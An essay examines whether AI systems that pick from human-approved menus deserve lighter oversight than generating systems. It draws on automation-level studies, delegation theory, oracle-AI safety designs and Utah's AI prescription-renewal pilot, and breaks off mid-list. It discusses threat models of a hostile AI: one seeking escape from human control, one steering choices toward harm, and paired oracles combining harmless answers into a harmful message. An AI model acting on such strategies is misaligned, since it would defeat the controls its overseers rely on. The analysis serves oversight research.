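# Selecting and generating: whether the difference should decide how much oversight an AI system gets

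## What it means for an AI system to select or to generate

Some AI systems select from existing outputs, while others generate new ones. Suppose two clinics each run a messaging service, and the same patient writes to both: "My chest feels tight and I'm frightened. Can it wait until morning?" At one clinic, doctors have written and approved 200 replies, and the software picks the one that best fits the message. At the other, a language model (software that learned to write from a very large body of text) composes a new reply, which nobody at the clinic sees before the patient does.

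The patient might even get the same sentence from both clinics, but the clinics differ in how much people could have known beforehand. It is natural to conclude that the clinic with the 200 replies can supervise its software less closely. That argument rests on four premises, the first being that people examined every possible output in advance. Testing it requires defining a few terms.

A system's *menu* is the set of outputs or actions it can produce. A menu is *closed* when it is finite, it is fixed before the system goes into use, and people have approved every item on it. The *case* is the situation in which the system must choose, such as a patient and a message, or the state of a machine. The *selection rule* is the mapping from cases to menu items, whether engineers wrote it or the system learned it from data. A *selecting system* takes every output from a closed menu, while a *generating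 system* can produce outputs that no person examined beforehand. Many systems fit neither definition neatly, and it is better to say which part of the definition they meet.

The menu and the selection rule are separate, so people can approve one without looking at the other. Doctors can read 200 replies in a day, but the rule has to assign a reply to every message that might arrive. For just ten messages, there are 200^10 possible assignments, or about 10^23. Some of these are excellent, while others send the hay fever reply to the patient with the tight chest.

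The same terms apply to *agents*, which are AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, usually by calling software tools such as a calendar or a database. An agent's menu consists of actions, and each action may change the case the agent faces next.

*Oversight* means human examination of a system, and it takes four forms. People can approve outputs in advance, as the doctors did. They can review single outputs, as a nurse would by reading each reply before it went out. They can monitor the system in use, for instance by counting how often it sends each reply and to which messages. And they can investigate after a patient has been harmed. A closed menu matters most directly for approval in advance, because it lets people approve every output, whereas a clinic with a language model can only test a sample. Both clinics can use the other three forms.

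### Three facts in one phrase

The phrase "choosing among human-approved options" covers three separate properties: people wrote the options, the set of options is finite, and people approved each one. The 200 replies have all three, so the phrase causes no confusion in that case.

A video feed is a recommender system, meaning software that ranks or picks existing items for a user. Suppose that people made every video on it. The number of videos at any moment is finite, but nobody at the company watched each one before the software could show it. The person who uploaded a video had presumably seen it, but not to judge whether it was suitable for a stranger on the other side of the world.

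The Duolingo English Test, an online language exam, has the reverse pattern. Generative models draft the questions and people then review them for bias and fairness, according to *Building a High Stakes Online Test with Human-in-the-loop AI*, a presentation at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Duolingo writes that its reviewers also check for accuracy. An algorithm then chooses each candidate's questions, based on how the candidate is doing, from a bank that Duolingo puts at tens of thousands of items. If reviewers pass every question individually, and the bank stays fixed while the exam is in use, the bank is a closed menu in the full sense, even though a machine drafted it.

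The number of items affects how reliable the approval is. At two minutes an item, a reviewer could read 200 replies in less than seven hours but would need 1,000 hours to read 30,000 exam questions.

A finite menu of outputs helps with oversight only when it is small enough for people to read through. A language model writes in word fragments called tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limit of 100 tokens per reply, its menu is finite but contains roughly 10^470 replies, far too many for people to read.

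Of the three facts, approval matters most. It requires a finite set, since nobody can approve an endless list item by item, but it does not require human authors. Authorship is still useful when someone investigates a mistake, because a doctor who wrote a reply can explain what she meant and which patients she had in mind. But it is weak evidence that anyone checked the reply for the way the software now uses it.

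### Who produces the options and who chooses

Once a system is running, either people or the AI may produce the options, and either may choose among them, which gives four combinations. A doctor who picks a drug from the hospital's approved list chooses among options that other people produced. The software with 200 replies chooses among options that people supply. When a designer asks an image generator for four logos and keeps one, the AI produces the options and the designer chooses. A chatbot that writes several drafts and sends the one it scores highest does both.

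The designer's arrangement is common. In current generative design tools, AI produces variations and people evaluate and select them, according to *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (2026). In *Atria Dawn* (2026), the developers of a large language model analysed 769 task records from 56 people who had worked on it, asking who proposed each option and who chose it. For decisions about methods and parameters, by far the most frequent pattern was that AI proposed and a person selected, at 55.4%. People made the final choice in 85.5% of these decisions and AI in 9.2%. By subtraction, people both proposed and chose in about 30%. For decisions about goals or scope, agents proposed the option in only 16.9%. These are participants' own accounts of a single project, so the percentages will not carry over to other workplaces, but they show that an AI system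 can contribute to a decision without making it.

In the two mixed arrangements, people contribute at different times. When people write the menu and software chooses from it, they do their thinking before the case exists. The doctors who approved the reply about chest pain had never heard of this patient. When software drafts options and a person picks one, that person can consider the case itself, and picking is a form of oversight because it involves reviewing individual outputs. A generating system used this way therefore has oversight that a selecting system running by itself lacks.

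The quality of that oversight depends on whether the person can tell a good draft from a bad one. How a tool frames and orders the options can sway the choice. The amount of work to oversee also matters. In a group of 22 people on the *Atria Dawn* project, the median participant's agents took 11 actions per prompt at the start of a four-week period and 28.5 by the end. The *Atria Dawn* developers worry that people may end up as reviewers "who can only say 'yes'".

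Giving a person the final say does not always help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared the combination with whichever did better alone. On tasks that required deciding among a finite set of options, the combination did worse by 0.27 standard deviations. On tasks that required creating open-ended content, it did better by 0.19, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made a complete decision and the person then had the final say. Results also depended on who was better alone, with combinations gaining when people outperformed the AI and losing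 when the AI outperformed people. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and stronger systems would tend to increase the number of tasks on which a human's final say reduces accuracy.

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) varied these roles in 20 experiments with 737 participants, reported in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal with code, which OpenAI's GPT-5 always wrote. Either a person or an AI gave GPT-5 instructions, and either a person or an AI decided after each round whether to keep the new picture or go back to the previous one. Other people then rated how closely the pictures resembled the original. When people gave the instructions, ratings of the final pictures did not differ significantly by who selected, averaging about 2.9 when an AI selected and 2.7 when people did. When an AI gave the instructions,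 ratings averaged about 1.7 when an AI also selected and about 2.3 when a person did.

So a human selector helped a lot when an AI gave the instructions but only a little when a person did. The instructor in this study neither draws the pictures nor picks between them, so the four combinations leave that role out. The size of the effects may change with newer models, since the experiments used models of the GPT-5 generation and the shortfall was already smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 as instructor and selector than with GPT-5.

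### Endsley and Kaber's experiment

Engineers divided work between people and machines in this way long before language models. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) splits the control of a machine or process into four functions. Monitoring is scanning displays to see what state the system is in. Generating is coming up with options or strategies for reaching the goal. Selecting is deciding on one of them, and implementing is carrying it out. A person, a computer or both can perform each function, and the paper defines ten levels of automation by varying which of them does. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists the levels as follows.

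| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
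| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty people took part in the 1999 study. The 1997 article describes what appears to be the same experiment more fully. University students watched coloured boxes of various sizes drift toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for any that reached the centre. The students could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two trials, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen three times and asked questions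 to test the student's situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was going on in the system.

Automating the implementing step helped performance most, but only while the automation worked. When it failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been doing the implementing. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Automating the selecting step lowered workload and raised situation awareness but improved performance only slightly.

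Whether joint generation of options is a bad idea seems to depend on whether one counts the boxes handled or the boxes missed. In the 1997 account, students handled fewer boxes at the levels with joint generation than at levels 2 and 3, where they did all the strategizing themselves. But they missed the fewest boxes at levels 7 and 8, and level 8 also has joint generation.

The workload result also conflicts with one from Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, in which another thirty people did a similar task at five of the levels while monitoring a gauge. The level of automation had little effect on their workload, which depended instead on the share of time the automation was switched on.

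The 1999 study supports the view that generating and selecting are separable tasks, and that handing one to a computer has different effects from handing over the other. This distinction is useful because the phrase "automating a decision" hides it. The study is much less helpful for deciding how closely people should oversee a system today, because it tested only thirty students on an artificial task, clearing boxes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study the control of complex industrial processes, object that models of this type have shown little use in predicting performance there, and they want research to move away from constrained artificial situations. Real machines of the period also offered few opportunities to test the higher levels of automation. In the NASA report *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, Kaber applied the taxonomy to the MD-11 airliner, whose automation often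 only helped pilots carry out actions. To model the higher levels, the project had to assume an additional expert system that would generate flight plans and choose among them.

The study has two gaps that matter more than its age. First, no level in the table has people alone generating the options and the computer alone selecting, as at the clinic with 200 replies. Second, the experiment tested interruptions in which the computer handed control back for a minute, not failures in which it kept running and picked the wrong option.

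## The case for lighter oversight of systems that only select

Doctors at the first clinic have read all 200 replies, so it seems reasonable for that clinic to do its checking once, before the service opens. The second clinic's language model can write something new at any time, so that clinic would have to keep checking for as long as the service runs.

The feeling that picking is tamer than writing is common outside medicine too. In 2023 the US Supreme Court heard a case about recommendation algorithms and the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts. Justice Neil Gorsuch remarked that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI chatbots aren’t protected by Section 230, Gorsuch says*. Gorsuch was talking about liability, but the argument about oversight starts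 from the same feeling. It has four premises:

1. People examined every possible output before the system went into use.
2. An approved option is acceptable in every case in which the system might choose it.
3. Approved options stay acceptable when the system uses several of them in sequence.
4. Choosing among acceptable options does no serious harm.

If all four are true, people can oversee the menu once instead of overseeing every output.

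Premises 2 and 4 look alike, but one can be false while the other is true, because premise 2 is about a single reply to one patient and premise 4 is about the pattern of choices. If the software always sent some patients its friendliest acceptable reply and others its curtest, the pattern might be at fault even though no single message was.

### What a closed menu guarantees

The argument is strong because it says nothing about how the software chooses. Let h(m, c) be the harm done by sending reply m in case c, and let t be the most harm the clinic will tolerate from one message. By premise 1, the doctors have seen every m. By premise 2, h(m, c) ≤ t for every reply and every case. The software follows some selection rule s, which sends reply s(c) in case c. Since s(c) is always one of the 200 replies,

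h(s(c), c) ≤ t for every case c, whatever s is.

However the system chooses among the 200 replies, the worst single outcome is the one the worst reply could cause. The doctors have therefore covered every possible way of matching replies to messages without having to examine any of those ways. The same bound would hold if an engineer swapped in a far more capable model, or if an intruder took over the software and picked replies out of spite, as long as the system could still send only those 200 replies.

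The argument for lighter oversight of systems that only select applies even to a system that is both capable and hostile, which is true of few other safety arguments. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A player may open one of N doors, one of which hides a prize. An adviser knows which door it is but may be trying to make the player lose. Following the advice wins with probability p, the chance that the adviser is friendly, and guessing wins with probability 1/N, so the player should listen whenever p is greater than 1/N. With 200 doors, the player should follow even an adviser that is 99% likely to be hostile, because this gives a 1% chance of winning instead of 0.5%, and the worst the adviser can do is send the player to an empty room.

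Their main example is chess, where a hostile adviser can do much more damage. It can recommend only legal moves, but plenty of legal moves lose the game. Miller and his co-authors expect such an adviser to steer toward positions where a bad move looks good and the opponent can punish it a few moves later. Restricting a system to a short list of options therefore gives no protection unless premises 2 and 3 also hold.

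Economists have studied a similar arrangement, called delegation, since the 1970s. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) describes Bengt Holmström's founding model, in which one party fixes a set of permitted actions and a better-informed delegate picks from it. The more closely the two parties' preferences agree, the more freedom the delegate should get.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026) applies this theory to an AI whose bias people do not know. The human sets a cap on the AI's choices. A higher cap lets the AI adapt better to the situation but does less to limit the effect of its bias. Under a technical condition, the best cap is the highest value that could be right minus the square root of the average squared bias. Suppose every number from 0 to 10 is equally likely to be right, and the AI aims too high by either 1 or 3, with equal probability. The average squared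 bias is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the best cap is 10 − √5, or about 7.8. The right number is above that cap in more than a fifth of cases, so the AI cannot choose it.

The theory supports the idea that people can limit a chooser they do not trust by limiting its options. But the best cap depends on how biased the AI is likely to be, so people still have to estimate its bias. The four-premise argument avoids this only through a much stricter requirement, that every item on the menu be acceptable in every case.

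Limiting an AI to a closed menu also usually makes it less useful. *Friend or Foe* (2025) models delegation to an AI that may or may not share its designer's goals, and rates each design by its payoffs in the worst and best cases. A closed menu improves the worst case and usually lowers the best. The 200 replies exclude every dangerous message the doctors could think of, but also whatever sentence would have suited this particular patient best. That loss may still be worth accepting, because the alternative requires so much of the AI. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), being willing to delegate whatever decision comes up requires the AI's values to match one's own almost perfectly.

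### The low-bandwidth Oracle

The fullest theoretical version of the argument comes from work on *Oracles*, AI systems that can only answer questions. Even an isolated AI can give harmful answers. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 argument by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that isolation offers little guarantee of safety if the AI's goals conflict with its users'. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) quotes a passage in which the same three writers suggest restricting the answers themselves, for example to "yes" and "no".

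In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned that suggestion into a design they call the low-bandwidth Oracle, which can answer only from a list of allowed answers. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and would give any answer that would free it from human control, so the design relies on the list containing no such answer.

People can draw up L, the list of allowed answers, by examining each answer. They can also estimate the length of the shortest message that could do damage and allow everything shorter, which doesn't require anyone to read the answers.

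The list supplies half of the question, and the reward supplies the other half. Suppose L is a list of companies and people want to know whose shares will do best next week. The Oracle names a company, people act on the answer if they wish, and at the end of the week the Oracle receives

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where o is its answer, |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is where the named company came in the week's ranking. With 500 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, naming the worst earns 0, and naming the one that came 50th earns about 0.90.

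Some answers are harder to score. If the Oracle recommends a research project and people fund it, they have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its own choice turned out. That comparison can be entirely subjective.

The design is safe only under certain conditions. One is that the Oracle's reward depends on its next answer alone. If its reward also depended on what happens many questions later, it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but do damage together.

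The other main condition is that the answer must not make itself true. If investors buy whatever the Oracle names, then naming a company raises its share price, and the Oracle is choosing the winner instead of predicting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers do not depend on anyone hearing them. Asking which night a comet will be brightest would qualify. They also accept questions that are "top answer preserving". To define this, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list and require that

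argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

with both maxima taken over the answers o′ in L. In words, the answer that would score best if the Oracle stayed silent must still score best when it speaks.

In a simulation for a companion design, each company's profit was 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 earns 7.8 if the Oracle predicts 6. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and that is well above what the company would have earned without a forecast. The Oracle in the companion design is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer, so finding a forecast that makes itself true earns it no extra reward. The low-bandwidth Oracle lacks that protection because people always see its answer.

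Some questions have several possible answers, each of which would become true if given. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly based on the forecast. In this example, the AI would be exactly right whether it published a probability of 10%, 60% or 90%.

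Suppose L contains just those three forecasts. The quadratic scoring rule, a standard way to reward accuracy, gives them expected scores of 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82, so the reward gives the AI no reason to prefer the forecast that lets the bank survive over the one that probably ruins it. A reviewer who approves forecasts for being accurate would pass all three. Every item on the list is true, yet the choice among them still decides whether people lose their savings. This is a counterexample to premise 4, and it requires neither a long list nor a hostile AI.

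Oesterheld and colleagues found a partial remedy for inaccuracy. When a forecast concerns only two outcomes and has limited influence on them, they can construct scoring rules under which the highest-scoring forecast is as close to accurate as one likes. They also proved that no rule can do this for more than two outcomes. But inaccuracy is not the problem in the bank example.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) deals with the choice more directly. It proposes an AI that estimates probabilities and is never rewarded in training for the effects of its answers. If several predictions would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. That seems the right response, but it weakens the argument for lighter oversight, because people now have to examine the selection rule as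 well as the options.

### Safe answers that combine

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against combining answers. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits (binary digits), which allows 2^5 = 32 messages. If a question they want to ask has 1,024 (2^10) possible answers, one message is too short.

They could sort the answers into 32 blocks of 32. One Oracle names the block and another the position within it. Each Oracle uses 5 bits, and the two together can identify any of the 1,024 answers.

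Whether this is safe depends on when people can check the first half. If they can confirm that the right answer lies in the named block before they start the second Oracle, they can reward the first and shut it down, so that neither has anything to gain from the other. If they can confirm nothing until both halves are in, the two Oracles succeed or fail together, and each could supply half of a harmful message. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that L containing only safe answers does not imply that L × L does. People approved the 32 messages in L, but not the 1,024 combinations that the pair can produce.

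The clinic's 200 replies make 40,000 ordered pairs and 8 million ordered triples. Most of these are surely harmless, but approval in advance was meant to replace that kind of assumption. The problem is most serious for AI agents, which act many times in a row. The newer work has no general solution either. Bengio and colleagues state their guarantee for a single predictor and leave combinations of several to future research.

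The restrictions also limit what people can ask. In *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to such Oracles, Armstrong acknowledged that users can no longer ask whatever they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms. They can still ask, in his example, which of a million AI safety projects to fund. The Oracle names one team, people choose another at random, and the Oracle earns its reward if its own team has done better after a year. Naming one item out of a million takes only 20 bits, so the Oracle has little room to hide anything in its answer. But nobody could study a million research projects before listing them, so a short answer doesn't guarantee that people can vet the options.

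### The objection that all generation is selection

The difference between selecting and generating starts to look doubtful if safe answers can combine into something nobody approved. An Oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can identify any one of 1,024 options in ten replies, and with enough replies it could spell out a novel.

Language models work in much the same way. They choose a token from a fixed vocabulary, add it to the text, and choose again. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. At one second per token, a person could review and approve them all in about 28 hours. The language model would then be choosing from a closed menu of approved items, which would make it a selecting system. Either it deserves the same light oversight as the software with 200 replies, or the argument for lighter oversight fails.

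*Why § 230 Likely Doesn't Provide Immunity for Libels Composed by ChatGPT*, a post on the American law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, considers a version of this objection, that a language model's output derives from words other people wrote. The post replies that the same is true of everyone's writing. Someone who copies each word of a defamatory sentence from a different web page is still responsible for the sentence, because they put the words together and none of the source pages contained the accusation.

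The same reply works for oversight, because choosing a smaller or larger unit only changes which of the four premises fails. If the items on the menu are tokens, people can examine them all, so premise 1 is true. But premise 3 fails completely. "Do", "not", "call", "an" and "ambulance" are all acceptable words, and approving them reveals nothing about the sentence they make. If the items are whole replies, premise 3 matters much less, because a reply is a single item, but premise 1 fails because there are too many replies to examine.

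The unit of output that matters for oversight is whatever takes effect before a person can step in. At both clinics that unit is the whole reply, because the patient reads it and acts on it. The unit would be a single token only if a nurse approved each token before the model wrote the next.

The two menus differ enormously in the number of replies they contain. The number of bits in a menu is log₂ of the number of items, which is how many yes-or-no answers it takes to single out one item. A menu of 200 replies has 7.6 bits. A doctor who spent five minutes reading and thinking about each reply could review them all in 1,000 minutes, or just under 17 hours. A 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is one of (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible strings, or about 1,661 bits. Reviewing them all at the same pace would take about 10^485 times the present age of the universe.

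Nearly all of those strings are gibberish that a good model would never write, but the sensible ones are still too many to read. Even if only two tokens made sense at each step, which is a very low estimate for ordinary prose, there would be 2^100 sensible answers, or about 10^30. Reading them would take some 10^25 years.

The distinction still holds despite the objection, but it has to be drawn differently. Both systems select in the mechanical sense, so the difference is whether people can read every option the system could select. When they can't, premise 1 is false.

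### A matter of degree

Awkwardly, a line drawn there moves with the budget, because how much people can read depends on how many of them there are, how long they have and how carefully they read. The table applies the same five minutes per item to several menus, including Duolingo's bank of exam questions, which is treated as 30,000 items.

| Menu | Items | Bits | Time to read once |
|---|---|---|---|
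| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Messages of 5 bits | 32 | 5 | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| The clinic's replies | 200 | 7.6 | 17 hours |
| Pairs of 5-bit messages | 1,024 | 10 | 85 hours |
| Bank of exam questions | 30,000 | 14.9 | 2,500 hours |
| Projects to fund | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 83,000 hours |
| Answers of 100 tokens | 10^500 | 1,661 | 8 × 10^498 hours |

A small clinic can manage 17 hours. A company with a high-stakes exam can pay for 2,500, a little over a year of one person's work. A government could in principle pay for 83,000 hours, or about 42 working years, though it probably would have no reason to. Nobody could do the amount of work in the last row. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, but it is still useful, like the distinction between a village and a city. The hard cases are menus of tens of thousands to millions of items, where "people approved every option"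 may be true, false or true only as a formality.

Small changes can move a system into that range. Suppose the clinic adds two blanks to each of its 200 replies, one for any of 50 medicines and one for any of 10 doses. That makes 200 × 50 × 10 = 100,000 possible messages, which would take over 8,000 hours to read. The doctors will probably check the 200 templates, 50 medicines and 10 doses separately, which is 260 items and takes less than 22 hours. But they won't have checked the combinations, and a dose that is fine for one medicine may be dangerous for another.

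People can sometimes examine a menu without reading every item on it. A thermostat that may choose any temperature from 18 to 24 degrees has infinitely many settings, so its menu is not closed by the definition used here. But an engineer can test both ends of the range and reason about the middle, because a small change in the setting makes a small change in the room. The caps in delegation theory and Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule about the length of messages work the same way. In each case, people approve a whole class of outputs for a reason that covers every member. Premise 1 should allow for this.

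The method works badly for text, because similar sentences, such as "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets", can have very different effects. A length limit may stop a message from carrying an elaborate manipulation, but even a one-word "yes" could be the wrong answer to a patient who asks whether the pain can wait until morning.

### Approval that misses things

Even when people can read every item on a menu, missing one unacceptable item breaks the guarantee, because the guarantee concerns the worst item. Suppose that 2% of draft items are unacceptable and that a careful reviewer misses one in ten of those. Among 200 replies there are 4 bad ones, and the chance of catching them all is 0.9^4, or about two in three. Among 30,000 items there are 600 bad ones, and the reviewer misses about 60.

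Adding reviewers catches more bad items but takes more time. If a second reviewer also misses one in ten, independently of the first, about 6 bad items remain. A third reduces the expected number to 0.6 and brings the total reading time to 7,500 hours. Real reviewers often share the same training and blind spots, so the true number would probably be higher. A few bad items among 30,000 may hardly matter with a well-behaved chooser, but the argument was that the system would be safe with any chooser, and a hostile one would look for those items.

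Approving a long menu after checking only a sample can let through many unacceptable items. A manager might be tempted to read 300 of the 30,000 items, find nothing wrong and approve the rest. If 1% of the bank were unacceptable, a random sample of 300 would still contain no bad items about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than 1% of the items are bad, but that still allows for almost 300 bad items in the bank.

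The second clinic could run the same test on its language model by reading 300 of the answers it has sent. If they are all acceptable, the clinic has equally good evidence that fewer than 1% of its answers are bad. Its evidence is better in one respect, because a sample of answers reflects what patients receive, whereas a sample of the menu counts every item equally, including those the software never sends. If the only bad item is the reply the software sends most often, a sample of the menu will probably miss it, but a sample of the answers will almost certainly include it. The case for overseeing a system more lightly than a language model is therefore weak if its menu was approved in bulk.

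Bulk approval is weaker still when an AI has drafted the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction that the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole made between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. A manager who signs off on 30,000 machine-written items after reading 300 has formal authority over all of them but real authority over very few. The signature is therefore poor evidence for premise 1 without a record of who read what, and for how long.

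If people approve a bad item on a fixed menu, they can delete it once they discover it, and the system will never send it again. Correcting a language model is less certain, because a model that has stopped writing one bad sentence may still write another that means the same thing.

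## When an approved option is wrong for the case

Deleting a reply helps only when the reply itself is bad. "This sounds like hay fever, and an antihistamine should help" is a good reply that no doctor would strike from the list, but it could kill the patient with the tight chest. Premise 2, that an approved option is acceptable in every case, rules out this problem by assumption.

If a system has 5 options and can tell 1,000 cases apart, there are 5 × 1,000 = 5,000 possible pairings of an option with a case, and the harm depends on the pairing. At five minutes each, people could approve the options in 25 minutes, but checking the pairings would take about 417 hours.

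Checking one particular selection rule would take less time. Each rule uses only 1,000 of the pairings, one per case, so people could check it in 83 hours. But their approval would no longer apply once an engineer retrained the system, whereas the four-premise argument was attractive because it covered every rule at once.

There are far more possible cases than approved options. If twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient matter, there are 2^20 possible combinations, or slightly over a million. Doctors manage this by grouping patients, with rules such as "never give this to anyone who has recently had a bleed". Those rules are about cases, so a list of approved drugs doesn't contain them.

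For some menus, premise 2 is close to true. An app that picks one of 200 approved background pictures can hardly pick a dangerous one. The premise becomes less plausible as the options become more powerful, since a drug strong enough to help one patient can usually harm another.

### Utah's list of renewable drugs

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in decisions to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test a product under supervision.

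The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed clinician must have already prescribed the drug, and it must be on a list of about 190. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

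A patient first proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. It then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor. Doctronic's product as a whole is not a selecting system, because the interview is an open-ended conversation. But the drugs come from a fixed list that people examined, and the AI's decision is close to a yes or no.

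The list went through fairly thorough vetting. After Doctronic's own clinical review, several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists examined it with the state's licensing division and recommended removing several more drugs, according to a 6 May memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). The state followed their advice before launch. The office says the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

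A list like this gives real protection. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the system has hard stops against dispensing controlled substances. If those stops work, no message can make it dispense an opioid.

The state's Medical Licensing Board had a different worry. It learned of the pilot only after the service was live, and on 20 April eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that "each refill requires reassessment" because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or may find a new side effect or drug interaction. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. This directly contradicts premise 2, since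 a drug that suited a patient in spring may not suit them in autumn.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) described the limits on the AI's scope and the questions the AI must ask, but the state's stated reason for carrying on was that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That is a good reason, but it doesn't depend on the list, because a clinic whose language model wrote each prescription from scratch could give the same one.

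The review is also temporary. Under the original agreement, physicians would check renewals in advance for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000, then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Spread over 190 drugs, 250 patients is an average of 1.3 per drug. The state later tightened this by requiring each group of medications to reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before leaving the first phase.

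Even 250 requests may not include a rare but dangerous case. If one in 500 patients who asked for more of a blood thinner had recently had an internal bleed, a sample of 250 requests would include no such patient about 61% of the time.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The table applies the percentages in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* to 1,000 imaginary requests.

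| AI's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72%) | First reviewer agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second reviewer agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician (28%) | Physician agreed (69%) | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious (31%) | 87 |

The state's summary figure was that 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one of two physicians. That figure is generous because the second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but never lower it. Nobody knows how many of the 655 another doctor would have questioned.

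Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals, judging each one on the information the AI had collected. The state has since started an independent evaluation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when the first reviewer did not agree with the AI, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the Board, adds that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk. These results are encouraging, but doctors who read the same transcript can all miss a fact that isn't in it.

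The company had earlier advertised a higher number, saying its system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Nolan (2026), in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs, physicians warn*. According to the agreement, that figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, which differ from requests by people with chronic conditions for more of the same drug. A system's record on one set of cases is weak evidence of how it will perform on another, even when the options are similar.

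Even passing a patient to a doctor, the last row of the table, can be wrong, because a patient who has to wait may run out of medicine. The office cites an estimate that links failure to take medication as prescribed to around 125,000 US deaths a year. Most of those deaths probably have nothing to do with slow renewals, but they show why a system that refused everyone would not be safe.

### Fewer drugs or more facts

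The May memorandum covers whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's electronic health record (EHR). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided that Doctronic should only have to encourage patients to share the record or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline. It argued in part that the list had "already excluded the medications for which a comprehensive EHR would matter most". By this reasoning, people can know less about the case if the options are safe enough.

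The same memorandum then proposes new restrictions on drugs that had survived the vetting:

- Flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, should come off the list.
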